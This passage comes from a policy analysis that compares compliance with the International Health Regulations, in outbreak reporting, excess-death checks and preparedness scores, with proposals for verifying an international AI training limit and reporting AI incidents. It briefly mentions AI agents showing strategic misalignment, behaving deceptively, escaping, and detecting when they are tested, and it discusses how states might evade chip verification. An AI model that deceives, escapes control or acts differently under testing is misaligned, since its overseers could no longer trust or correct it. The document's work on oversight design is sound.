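| Covid, China, 2020 | Partial and late | Restrictions almost everywhere by the end of March |
| Omicron, South Africa, 2021 | Prompt | Over 30 countries banned travel within days |

Other governments imposed restrictions every time, whether or not the affected state had been honest, which fits Worsnop's argument that governments cannot credibly promise restraint in advance. But these outbreaks are famous partly because the world reacted to them. A list like this leaves out the many small outbreaks that governments report and that lead to no bans.

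### What delays across many outbreaks show

Timing studies deal with this problem by including ordinary outbreaks. Most compare the date of an official report with an earlier date, such as the first symptoms or the first unofficial report. Chan and colleagues found that WHO's published notices came 16 days after the first informal report for outbreaks between 1996 and 2006. Mondor and colleagues found that government sources lagged other sources by 10 days for 1996 to 2009. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* (2013) found a gap of about four days between WHO and ProMED-mail, an email service health workers use to share outbreak news. These figures don't establish that reporting steadily improved, because the studies covered different diseases and compared different sources.

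The 2013 study also found that the length of a country's gap was associated with civil liberties and human development, and that the gap had narrowed around the adoption of the 2005 rules. By its own account, the study used development data from a single year and could not separate openness from good communications infrastructure. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* (2014) has a similar limitation. A free press may force a government to speak sooner, but countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more laboratories.

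Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) used data on how promptly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to test whether delays came from an inability to report or from an unwillingness to face the trade and travel barriers that might follow. It found that both mattered, and concluded that better surveillance would not be enough unless governments also reduced the economic and political harm that reporting can bring. The meningitis study by Laxminarayan and colleagues also suggests that willingness matters. The Hajj vaccination rule was associated with the largest fall in reporting among countries that had reported relatively few cases in earlier years, and the later offer of vaccine led countries that had not reported before to start reporting.

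*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a 2026 study of field epidemiologists, found that reporting was hindered by shortages of staff, tests and money and by political and bureaucratic barriers to passing reports upward. The respondents wanted better equipment and a culture of reporting that politicians support. Their accounts concern the levels below national government, where a report can stall before it reaches a minister who could withhold it.

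A timing study cannot show why a report was delayed, so a two-week wait for a laboratory to test a sample looks the same as a two-week wait for permission to release the result. It also misses outbreaks that no one ever reported, which are probably the worst cases of concealment. And it usually stops measuring at the first public report. Wuhan would look fairly good in such a dataset, with about four weeks from the first known illness to a public bulletin, because the genome and case data were withheld after that. Tanzania would also look good, since it reported its first cases in March 2020 and stopped reporting only later.

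Case histories can show who knew what on which day, as the Wuhan documents do, which helps distinguish delays caused by slow laboratory work from deliberate ones, but not how common each kind is. Together, case histories and timing data support, with moderate confidence, the conclusion that fear of the consequences delays reports, even in states able to detect outbreaks. They are much weaker evidence of how long the delay is, because nobody can observe how quickly the same government would have reported if it had nothing to fear.

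### Copying the health rules for AI incidents

Some proposals for AI incidents borrow directly from the IHR. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, set out eight criteria for deciding when an incident in one country needs a response from several. An assessor applies them in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude it, as with some military uses?
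3. Does it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the parameters that make up a trained model) or loss of control by the developer? If so, it needs escalation immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should treat them as one?
5. Has harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require other countries?
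7. Would irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes: a coordinated international response, an alert to other countries, or no international action. The third criterion copies the IHR rule that countries must always report even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox and SARS. The Covid virus was not on that list in December 2019 because nobody knew it existed, so officials had to assess the outbreak using the treaty's four general questions. A fixed list for AI would probably have the same gap, since the first incident of a new kind is the least likely to be on it.

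Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied the criteria to ten real and structured incidents. Five qualified for escalation, including an espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used AI. Two led to an alert, one of them a case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent. The assessors discarded the other three, which included an alleged plot to use ricin and a case of military AI targeting. They discarded the military case at the second criterion, where the framework follows the exclusions in current law. This could be a serious gap for an AI limit, because a government's most advanced projects might be military, and its rival would most want to know about those.

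The same exercise found that current AI laws often require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The serious-incident categories in the EU's AI Act also mostly require that harm has already occurred. But a developer whose weights have been stolen can't see what the thief does with them, so it may never learn of harm that would require a report. The health rules are stricter because they require states to report on the basis of risk, whereas a rule like California's would have let Wuhan wait for evidence of damage.

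Some harms also build up without a single triggering event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of such harms, as banks do with fraud losses. Epidemiologists similarly look for more pneumonia than usual. But the method needs a baseline, and companies do not yet use the same definitions.

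All of this would help with detection, which was the least blameworthy part of the Wuhan delay. Clear criteria help an honest official know when to report, but they do much less about an official who already knows and has been told to keep quiet. No version of the eight questions reduces the harm that follows from reporting an outbreak or raises the penalty for hiding one, and the evidence on outbreaks suggests that these consequences matter at least as much.

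In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) criticises the outcome of the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, where the United States proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. By several accounts, the channel was at first just an open line between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. Yang argues that the Cold War hotline is the wrong model because nuclear weapons are held by a few states, in known places and under a chain of command, while AI models spread across borders through ordinary use. By September 2026, Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

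The argument is convincing for models that are already in use. A flaw in a widely used model can cause trouble in dozens of countries at once, and a phone line between two ministers would reach only two of them. The argument works less well for an AI limit, which would apply to training. Frontier training takes place in large data centres in a few countries, which makes it more like missiles than viruses. The health system is also not an encouraging model for China and the United States in particular. China withheld data from WHO in January 2020, and by the end of that month the United States had barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. A permanent technical body might do better than two ministers, but WHO is such a body and still had to wait weeks for data.

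### Who would pay for the report

When a government reports an outbreak, travel and trade bans may hurt its whole economy, but the hospital that found the first patient usually doesn't bear those losses. If an AI incident were reported, the first losses would fall on a company, which could lose customers, face lawsuits, or have to withdraw a product. The company would also know the most about what happened, so the people who would lose money from a report are close to the people who decide whether to make it.

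The company's government has more mixed interests. It may want to know about a fault in a private company's product but be slow to tell a foreign rival. A report could reveal what the model can do, give the rival an argument for tighter controls, or damage a company that the government regards as a national asset. News of a serious incident would therefore have to pass from engineers to executives, then to a regulator, and finally to a foreign government, and someone at each stage could stop it. Reports from a Wuhan hospital to WHO had to pass through the same kind of chain, and they stalled at more than one point. Fear of superiors and deliberate withholding by national authorities would probably both occur with AI incidents too.

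Slow detection is more of a problem for AI incidents than for training runs, because a company may take a long time to notice that a model has been behaving deceptively. Gomez and Machado add that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them. An AI body that relied only on what companies and governments chose to tell it would miss such cases, which is a reason to give it a counterpart to WHO's right to follow up unofficial reports.

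Other countries would probably punish a country that reported an AI incident, perhaps more readily than they punish one that reports an outbreak. A country that bans flights loses trade and tourists, whereas one that bans a foreign AI model may help its domestic companies, so the ban could be attractive even when the risk is small. But a ban would also hurt businesses that depend on the model, and it would be hard to enforce if anyone could download the model's weights. Researchers have counted travel bans, but no one has yet done a similar study of how governments respond to AI incident reports, so this prediction is based on incentives alone.

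Industries that handle dangerous technology have tried to make incidents easier to report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared nine of these industries in the United States, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that few reporting systems succeed at both teaching safety lessons and punishing those at fault, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer information, and they suggest a separate system for each purpose. The US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees, and one study estimated that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach its reporting systems. But these collisions are seldom the pilot's fault, so they are easier to report than an AI model's escape after someone skipped a test.

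Wei and Heim also note that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. Both mandates required reports to domestic or EU authorities, and the Chinese one covered "illegal content". A company could therefore comply fully without any rival government learning of the incident.

An AI limit would sharpen the conflict between learning and punishment. If a government discovers that one of its companies is secretly training a model above the ceiling, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires it to report and halt the run, but also provides for sanctions against violators. A government that expected sanctions for a breach it had not ordered would have a reason to stop the run and say nothing. The members could agree beforehand not to sanction a state that promptly reports and halts a company's run. They would also have to limit that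 protection, or a government could let a company train a forbidden model, report it once the work was finished and keep the result.

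## Checking states' claims against independent measurements

The case against Chinese officials rests partly on leaked documents, which exist for very few outbreaks. Death registers offer a more general check. A government that miscounts or hides its Covid deaths usually still records that people died, so researchers can compare total deaths with the number expected in a normal year. Article 6 requires states to report the number of deaths to WHO where possible, so this comparison is relevant to compliance.

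### Estimating excess deaths

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected from earlier years. Russia registered about 1.80 million deaths in 2019 and about 2.14 million in 2020, a rough excess of 340,000. The government's daily bulletins had attributed about 57,000 deaths to Covid by the end of 2020, about a sixth of that. Russian deaths had been falling before the pandemic, so the expected number for 2020 should be a little below the 2019 figure. After adjusting for such trends, the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, puts Russia's excess at 6.25 times its reported Covid deaths.

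Not all of that excess was due to Covid. Some people died of other illnesses because hospitals were full or they were afraid to go, while distancing prevented deaths by nearly eliminating influenza. Excess deaths can also be lower than reported Covid deaths, as they were by 15 percent in France in 2020.

Governments reported 5.42 million Covid deaths for 2020 and 2021. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) gives 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide for the same period, with a 95 percent interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million. This slightly revised WHO's first estimate of 14.91 million. A later estimate, in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, totals 15.86 million.

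The precision of the WHO estimates depends on what each country recorded.

| Country | Excess deaths, 2020–21 | 95 percent interval | Data on total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4.74 million | 3.31 to 6.45 million | 17 of 36 states and territories |
| Russia | 1.07 million | 1.05 to 1.10 million | Complete |
| Indonesia | 1.03 million | 0.75 to 1.29 million | Part of the country |
| United States | 0.93 million | 0.89 to 0.98 million | Complete |

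Only 100 countries had monthly national death figures, including 6 of the 47 in WHO's African region. For countries with no usable figures, Msemburi and colleagues predicted deaths from other information, such as income, the share of Covid tests that came back positive and the reported Covid death rate. Using the reported death rate weakens the check. Neumayer and Plümper (2022) point out in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* that a government that under-reports Covid deaths and publishes no total death figures also lowers its own predicted excess deaths.

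Even with good records, estimates of excess deaths depend on the choice of baseline. WHO's standard method gave Germany 195,000 excess deaths. The researchers then noticed that it had adjusted German deaths upwards in some earlier years but not in 2019, which created a false downward trend. With unadjusted data and a straight-line trend, the estimate fell to 122,000.

### Weak records or political choice

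A country may under-report Covid because it has too few tests and doctors, or because its government prefers a lower number. The gap between reported figures and independent measurements looks the same either way, so researchers compare many countries to see which characteristics are associated with it.

Neumayer and Plümper calculated the gap between excess and official deaths for each month from March 2020 to December 2021. Their more reliable sample has 93 countries that published total deaths. After adjustment for infections, age, vaccination, income, the strictness of Covid rules and expert ratings of government effectiveness, the most autocratic countries under-reported by 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people per month than the most democratic ones. Government effectiveness had no clear association with the gap in this sample. The effectiveness ratings partly measure whether civil servants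 are independent of politicians, so adjusting for them may have removed some of the political effect.

The result holds with three of the four measures of democracy that Neumayer and Plümper tried. With the fourth, the Polity index, it is weaker and disappears in a larger sample that includes predicted deaths. They also say their method cannot prove intent in any single country, but they make an exception for Belarus, which they accuse of fabricating its figures. Belarus never reported more than 11 Covid deaths in a day before 18 August 2021.

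Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, give weak records a larger role. Using estimates by *The Economist* for up to 175 countries, they find that more capable states under-report less, and that this effect is stronger in democracies. They argue that an honest count requires officials able to register deaths and leaders willing to publish the number. Aizenman, Cukierman and colleagues (2022), in *Gaps Between Official and Excess Covid-19 Mortality Measures*, also find smaller gaps where citizens have more say and governments are more accountable. But in a summary for VoxEU, they concede that well-governed countries also tend to be richer and have older populations, and that they cannot rank these causes with their data.

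Comparing regions of one country avoids part of that problem. A study of Russian regions published by the Cato Institute finds more manipulation where civil society and regional institutions were weaker. According to the study, total deaths are a good yardstick even in Russia because many separate registers record each death, so falsifying the total would take far more coordination than changing the cause on some certificates.

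The broadest test, *Manipulation of information in times of crisis* (Karlinsky and Shayo, 2026), covers 134 countries. Their governments reported 5.08 million Covid deaths for 2020 and 2021, while the estimated total was 12.47 million. Between 45 and 55 percent of governments misreported, and their ability to diagnose and record deaths did not explain most of the misreporting. Misreporting was greater where governments faced fewer institutional constraints and in countries with a communist past. Karlinsky and Shayo do not claim to have shown causes. According to Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World’s Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*, they acknowledge that some health services record a Covid death only when they are certain of it. This breaks WHO's guidelines but is not necessarily meant to deceive.

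Studies disagree most sharply about elections. Karlinsky and Shayo find more misreporting in countries that held elections during the pandemic. Kpeli, Schulze and Zakharov find that democratic governments with an election ahead reported deaths more truthfully. They rely on presidential election dates set before the virus appeared, which makes it less likely that something else explains the difference. Both findings could be right, since many of the elections in a sample of 134 countries are not competitive. Underreporting deaths before a vote is riskier for a leader who faces a free press, which could expose it just before the vote, than for one who controls the newspapers.

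Together, the studies make it likely that political choice added a great deal to the errors that weak records caused in Covid reporting, although they identify few of those responsible. Political choice would probably distort reports about AI too. A government with few domestic checks could more easily file a false report about a training run, and China has fewer such checks than the United States. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a secret military project would also be hidden from the American press and most of Congress.

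### Unofficial reports and silent governments

Article 9 of the IHR lets WHO follow up unofficial reports from newspapers, networks of doctors and other states. WHO must assess a report and ask the government concerned to verify it before acting on it. Other governments also have a duty to share what they find. For example, a government that finds an imported case should tell WHO within 24 hours if it can.

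If the government does not answer, WHO can repeat the request and offer to help assess the event. If the government refuses the help and the risk is serious enough, Article 10 allows WHO to share what it knows with other states. Article 11 also lets WHO inform the public in some circumstances, for instance when news of the event is already circulating and people need an authoritative account. WHO cannot send investigators without the government's consent.

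Tanzania tested these powers shortly before Covid. On 10 September 2019 WHO learned from unofficial reports that someone in Dar es Salaam had died of suspected Ebola. The government said it had no Ebola cases but did not send the clinical details WHO requested. On 21 September WHO publicly reported that it had not received them, which was close to the strongest step it could take.

Excess deaths are not part of this procedure and would be of little use in it. A national total rises visibly only after an epidemic has killed many people, and China had reported 17 deaths when Wuhan locked down. The data also arrive late. WHO usually receives national death figures a year or more after the deaths, and it published its first global estimate in May 2022. Some countries publish monthly totals, which exposed gaps like Russia's sooner, but still months after the first wave. SCCEI's *Elite Death Notices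 Expose the Hidden Toll of China’s Zero-COVID Exit* describes how researchers had to infer the toll of the wave that followed China's abrupt reopening in December 2022 from the death notices of prominent people, and published their estimate in 2025.

None of this could alter a government's decisions in early 2020. The prospect of later exposure also deterred little misreporting, since, as Neumayer and Plümper note, nobody had taken a government to court over it. The check may also work less well next time. Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths during the pandemic, and Neumayer and Plümper suspect that other governments would have done the same if they had realised sooner what the totals could reveal.

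### Verifying an AI limit

An AI limit needs checks that work before a training run finishes, and these usually start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer could split one run across several sites. Governments would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and compare the result with factory and sales records. Like excess deaths, a shortfall would show that something was missing, but not where it went or why. Chips sold or smuggled before the agreement would make the shortfall harder to interpret.

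Inspectors then have to make sure the chips stay where they are, which they could do now with cameras and repeat visits. A future chip could instead prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply, because anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else.

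Inspectors would then visit the data centres and decide which ones to monitor. They could ignore facilities without AI chips, but might need to monitor those with only a modest number. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to spread their training over many sites, and give a site with 5,000 chips as an example.

Inspectors must then establish what the chips have been computing. They could use compute accounting, which subtracts the chip-hours used by verified work from the total a site could have supplied. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, takes about 280,000 chip-hours at full speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.3 million chip-hours a month. The run would use less than 4 percent of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the month's computing to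 rule it out. If the developer spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 percent of that year's computing. Real training is less efficient, so a run would take more chip-hours and inspectors could leave a slightly larger share unaccounted for.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to check what a state's AI chips are doing. Security features inside the chips could log their activity, devices on the network cables could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use and other physical signals. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether they get the same result, but they would need a computing cluster that both sides trusted not to leak the code. A cruder option is to cut the data links between small groups of chips, so that the groups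 can still run finished models but cannot efficiently train a large one together.

Baker and colleagues propose three further layers that depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These matter most for hidden sites. Each of the six layers is meant to detect violations independently, so a violator would have to evade all of them.

| Method | Main use | Readiness |
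|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Locating declared chips | Available now, if governments allow access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Finding hidden sites and false declarations | Available now, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Cutting links between groups of chips | Preventing large training runs | Likely to need only minor changes to existing technology |
| Chips that prove their location | Locating chips remotely | Needs better protection against tampering |
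| Network devices and sensors | Checking declared computing | Needs development; one design might take under two years |
| Security features inside chips | Checking declared computing | Some exist, but not yet secure enough against a state |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Checking declared computing | Needs a cluster both sides trust |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most verification methods need years of research, but that countries could still verify many agreements soon if they let inspectors in, because access can often replace technology. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to frontier development and so has a reason to find a halt feasible. But Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, which does not share that commitment, reach a similar view of the technical methods, expecting that states could evade the devices on and around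 chips until researchers make substantial progress.

An inspector with enough access to confirm what a data centre is training may also learn how the training is done, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets or concentrate power. A government that intends to keep the limit might still refuse access for these reasons.

### Hidden sites and hidden research

Power use and satellite images can reveal large data centres. Baker and colleagues class imagery as a supplement to their six layers, and the draft treaty's low ceiling makes it even less useful. About 380 H100s running at full speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. They would cost about $12 million at the draft's prices and, at 700 watts each, draw about 270 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. Satellite images would not distinguish such a building from others. A run a hundred times larger, finished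 in three months, would need about 12,700 chips and 9 megawatts, which is harder to conceal. Baker and colleagues' proposed system is also meant for thousands of chips running for months, so it would miss many runs that the draft treaty bans.

The treaty's restrictions on research are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, from automated reviews of a company's code to sting operations. Researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and some ideas can only be shown to work at scale. Inspectors could therefore look for unfamiliar methods in the training code at monitored data centres,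 which would stop a secret laboratory from using its discoveries there.

Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence as the best ways to find covert projects, and both could start quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families. But whistleblowing depends on people knowing the secret. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to frontier AI today, but AI systems are taking over more of the work, and a project run mostly by AI has fewer employees who might talk. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult problem because, after enough automation, a hidden project would need only computing power.

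One of the 28 methods works much like estimating excess deaths. Inspectors would test new models and look for improvements that the permitted computing and research could not explain. But demographers can predict next year's deaths fairly well from the last five years, whereas nobody can yet accurately predict a model's abilities from the computing and research used to build it. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. An unexplained improvement would justify an investigation but would not prove a breach.

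### Testing a public record of AI incidents

The parties to an agreement would also need to know about incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, with the collision reports that California requires from every company testing such cars. Companies must file these reports within ten days and face penalties if they don't.

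The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, such as rare occurrence or rapid expansion, once using the database and once using the official reports. The two classifications matched in 15.3 percent of the 85 months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The database had no incidents in 46 of those months, although California recorded at least one collision in every month. Analysis of the official reports also found five points where the pattern changed, only two of which appeared in the database.

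The test compared phases, not individual incidents, so it doesn't show what share of collisions the database missed. It also compared somewhat different sets of collisions, since companies must report minor ones that no newspaper would cover. Abraham and colleagues found that a person reading the database's reports could identify important changes, such as Cruise's arrival and withdrawal. But they already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test.

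For an AI agreement, this result is a reason not to rely on press reports to show whether incidents are becoming more common. News reports would still be useful in the way WHO uses them, to prompt questions to governments. California had better data because the law required companies to report and because the miles driven were counted. Without that count, a rise in incidents could mean either that cars had become more dangerous or that there were more of them. The companies filed the reports themselves, so the data still depended partly on their honesty.

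### Whether the checks would be fast enough

Independent checks on AI at declared sites could give results much sooner than death statistics. Inspectors who audited chip-hours every month might catch a three-month training run before it finished. If Gan's threshold of about a third is roughly right, even imperfect audits could deter cheating at these sites, but a government set on cheating would use undeclared ones.

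No one knows how quickly a hidden site would be detected. A whistleblower may come forward in the first week, after the model is finished, or never. The 380-chip example suggests that a small forbidden run could easily finish before anyone noticed. A project large enough to overtake the frontier would need more chips, staff and electricity, and so would leave more traces. The checks are therefore most likely to deter large violations. If a ceiling is so low that small runs also break it, inspectors will miss some of them, and members may come to doubt the whole agreement.

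Detection also has to lead to a decision. WHO waited weeks for China's case data because the IHR attached no consequence to the delay, and Turkey could end the comparison by withholding its figures. Baker and colleagues suggest counting refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right and presuming that it hides a worse one, as nuclear inspectors can. A government that blocked an audit would then gain little time, provided the other members had agreed beforehand how many days they would wait.

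## Preparedness scores and what they predicted

When Covid began, three sets of preparedness scores rated how ready countries were for an outbreak. These scores can be used to test the capacity explanation that Chayes and Chayes favour. If weak capacity caused non-compliance, low-scoring states should have broken the health rules most often.

### Who fills in the scores

| Measure | Who gives the scores | Countries covered | What it rates |
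|---|---|---|---|
| Annual self-assessment | The government itself | All 196 parties to the IHR, as a legal duty | 15 core capacities, on levels 1 to 5 |
| Joint External Evaluation | Foreign and domestic experts, if the government volunteers | More than 100 by 2022 | 19 technical areas, on levels 1 to 5 |
| Global Health Security Index | Researchers using public information | 195 | Six categories, from 0 to 100 |

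WHO created a questionnaire for the self-assessments in 2010 and has revised it several times. It added the external evaluations in 2016, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, because governments might rate themselves too generously. A state is supposed to have an external evaluation every four or five years and use the self-assessments to track its progress in between (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*).

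The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit and first published it in October 2019. The average country scored 40.2 out of 100, and the United States came first with 83.5. The Index also scores countries on "risk environment", one of its six categories, which includes government effectiveness, infrastructure and public confidence in government.

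Governments rated their own preparedness higher than external evaluators did. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 pairs of self-assessments and external evaluations that 93 states completed in the same year between 2016 and 2023. On a 100-point scale, where one level is worth 20 points, the self-assessments were 13 points higher on average. Rich countries overrated themselves by about as much as poor ones. The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–17 to 6 points in 2022–23, but WHO had also revised both forms to make their questions more similar, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from governments rating themselves more candidly. In the latest editions, scores still differed clearly on only 3 of 28 matched items. One of these was the work of the national focal point, the office that sends a state's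 notifications to WHO.

### Early tests and the wrong relation

The first studies found that the scores were of little use. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) examined 26 countries that had reported an imported case by 20 February 2020. Excluding Nepal, an outlier, the likely number of infected travellers from China explained about 63 percent of the variation in how soon countries detected the case. The preparedness scores added almost nothing to that explanation.

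The scores were no better at predicting deaths. By 1 July 2020, countries with higher scores had reported slightly more Covid deaths per million people. The correlation was 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the external evaluations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Age was a better predictor, since each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 percent more deaths.

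Timing was part of the problem. High-scoring countries tend to have busy airports, so many of them had their first wave early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom for longer. The correlation between their unchanged Index scores and their death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, so higher-scoring countries now tended to have lower death rates.

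### Correcting for age and missing deaths

High-scoring countries also record their Covid deaths more completely, which makes them look worse in official figures. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that official counts captured about 75 percent of estimated Covid deaths in the high-income region and about 9 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. After adjustment for income, a country with a 10 percent higher Index score recorded a 10.6 percent larger share of its Covid deaths.

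Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used estimated excess deaths instead of reported ones. To allow for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died if each age group there had died of Covid at the American rate. A country with 18,000 excess deaths and 10,000 expected ones has a ratio of 1.8, close to the world average.

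Before the age adjustment, the correlation between Index scores and excess death rates was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. After the adjustment, it was −0.39. With income held constant, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower. The 2024 study found a similar reversal. Before vaccines were widespread, a 10 percent higher score went with 15.7 percent fewer age-adjusted deaths in the first 100 days of a country's epidemic and about 10 percent fewer in the first 300. The 300-day estimate falls just short of statistical significance.

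These results are less secure than they look. The 2023 finding depends on excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. It disappeared when the researchers used estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which they argue rely more on official Covid counts. That may be true, but all estimates for countries without death registers come from models, so nobody can check which is most accurate. Some of the researchers also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the Index.

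The parts of the Index most specific to outbreaks predicted deaths less well than broader measures such as government effectiveness. The age-adjusted ratio had a correlation of −0.60 with government effectiveness, but only −0.14 with laboratory strength and −0.12 with real-time surveillance, and neither of the last two was clearly different from zero. A high score may therefore mostly indicate a rich, well-run country.

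*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that reading. Across 59 countries with complete monthly death records, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relation mostly faded within advanced and emerging economies separately. A modest effect is easy to miss in groups that small, so this weakens the case for the Index without refuting it. PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reports that higher Index scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in countries that are not islands, but had no meaningful relation to it among islands. Islands could probably keep the virus out at the border, which requires less of what the Index measures.

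### Trust and the Lancet study

The best-known study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022), found that neither the external evaluations nor the Index had a meaningful association with infections per person or deaths per infection in 177 countries up to September 2021. It adjusted each outcome for conditions such as age, income, altitude and season, then tested 28 possible influences on the remaining differences between countries. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored low and did comparatively well.

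Trust predicted infections better than preparedness scores did. Countries where more people trusted the government, or said that most people can be trusted, had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government might have prevented 12.9 percent of infections worldwide (uncertainty interval 5.7 to 17.8). Doing the same for trust in other people might have prevented 40.3 percent (24.3 to 51.4). Trust had no clear link to the share of infected people who died.

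Bollyky and colleagues stress that their study was not designed to identify causes. Low trust in other people was correlated with income inequality and corruption, so it may be a proxy for wider social problems. The study also left about 61 percent of the variation in infections unexplained. Still, trust could plausibly reduce infections, because distancing and vaccination depend on millions of people doing as they are asked. Among richer countries, those with more trust vaccinated more people.

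The Lancet study and the 2023 study both used IHME's estimates of deaths, so their disagreement must have another source, probably their methods. Total deaths are the product of infections and deaths per infection, so preparedness could reduce each by too little to detect separately and still have a visible effect on the total. The Lancet study also adjusted for differences in body weight, smoking and air pollution, while the 2023 study did not. A well-run health ministry may influence some of these, in which case the adjustment removed part of the ministry's effect.

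The evidence supports a modest link between preparedness and fewer deaths, mostly visible after corrections that are themselves uncertain. WHO's evaluations are meant to find gaps for governments to fill, and they may do that well, but they were never meant to rank countries or forecast a pandemic.

### Poor outcomes and broken rules

None of these studies measured compliance. A country can follow every rule and still lose many people, and New Zealand lost few after closing its border against WHO's advice. The 2023 study included an indicator for IHR reporting and disaster planning, and its correlation with the death ratio was 0.05, close to zero. So even a strong link between weak capacity and deaths would not show that weak capacity makes states break rules.

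Low preparedness is almost by definition a failure to meet the duty to build core capacities, because a state with poor laboratories after the deadline has not done what the treaty requires. Elhakim, Ghazy and Samhouri, who worked for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office, report in *How the IHR (2005) Shaped the COVID-19 Pandemic Response* (2024) that some countries in the region struggled to meet their obligations, particularly on preparedness. Money and training are an obvious remedy.

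Border restrictions are harder to explain this way. WHO reported in 2022 that many of the governments that explained their restrictions cited weak health systems. They feared that their health services could not cope with an outbreak, so they said they had to rely on the border. This is the most direct evidence for the capacity explanation because it comes from the governments themselves.

The reasons governments gave WHO for their travel restrictions are selective evidence, because governments chose what to report. WHO learned of only some of the restrictions, and only some of the notices it received gave reasons. Its revised guidance of 29 February 2020 had also made weak capacity the safest reason to give. The same government might report good surveillance in its annual self-assessment and cite weak capacity when it closed its border. WHO holds both documents and could compare them, but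 outsiders can't.

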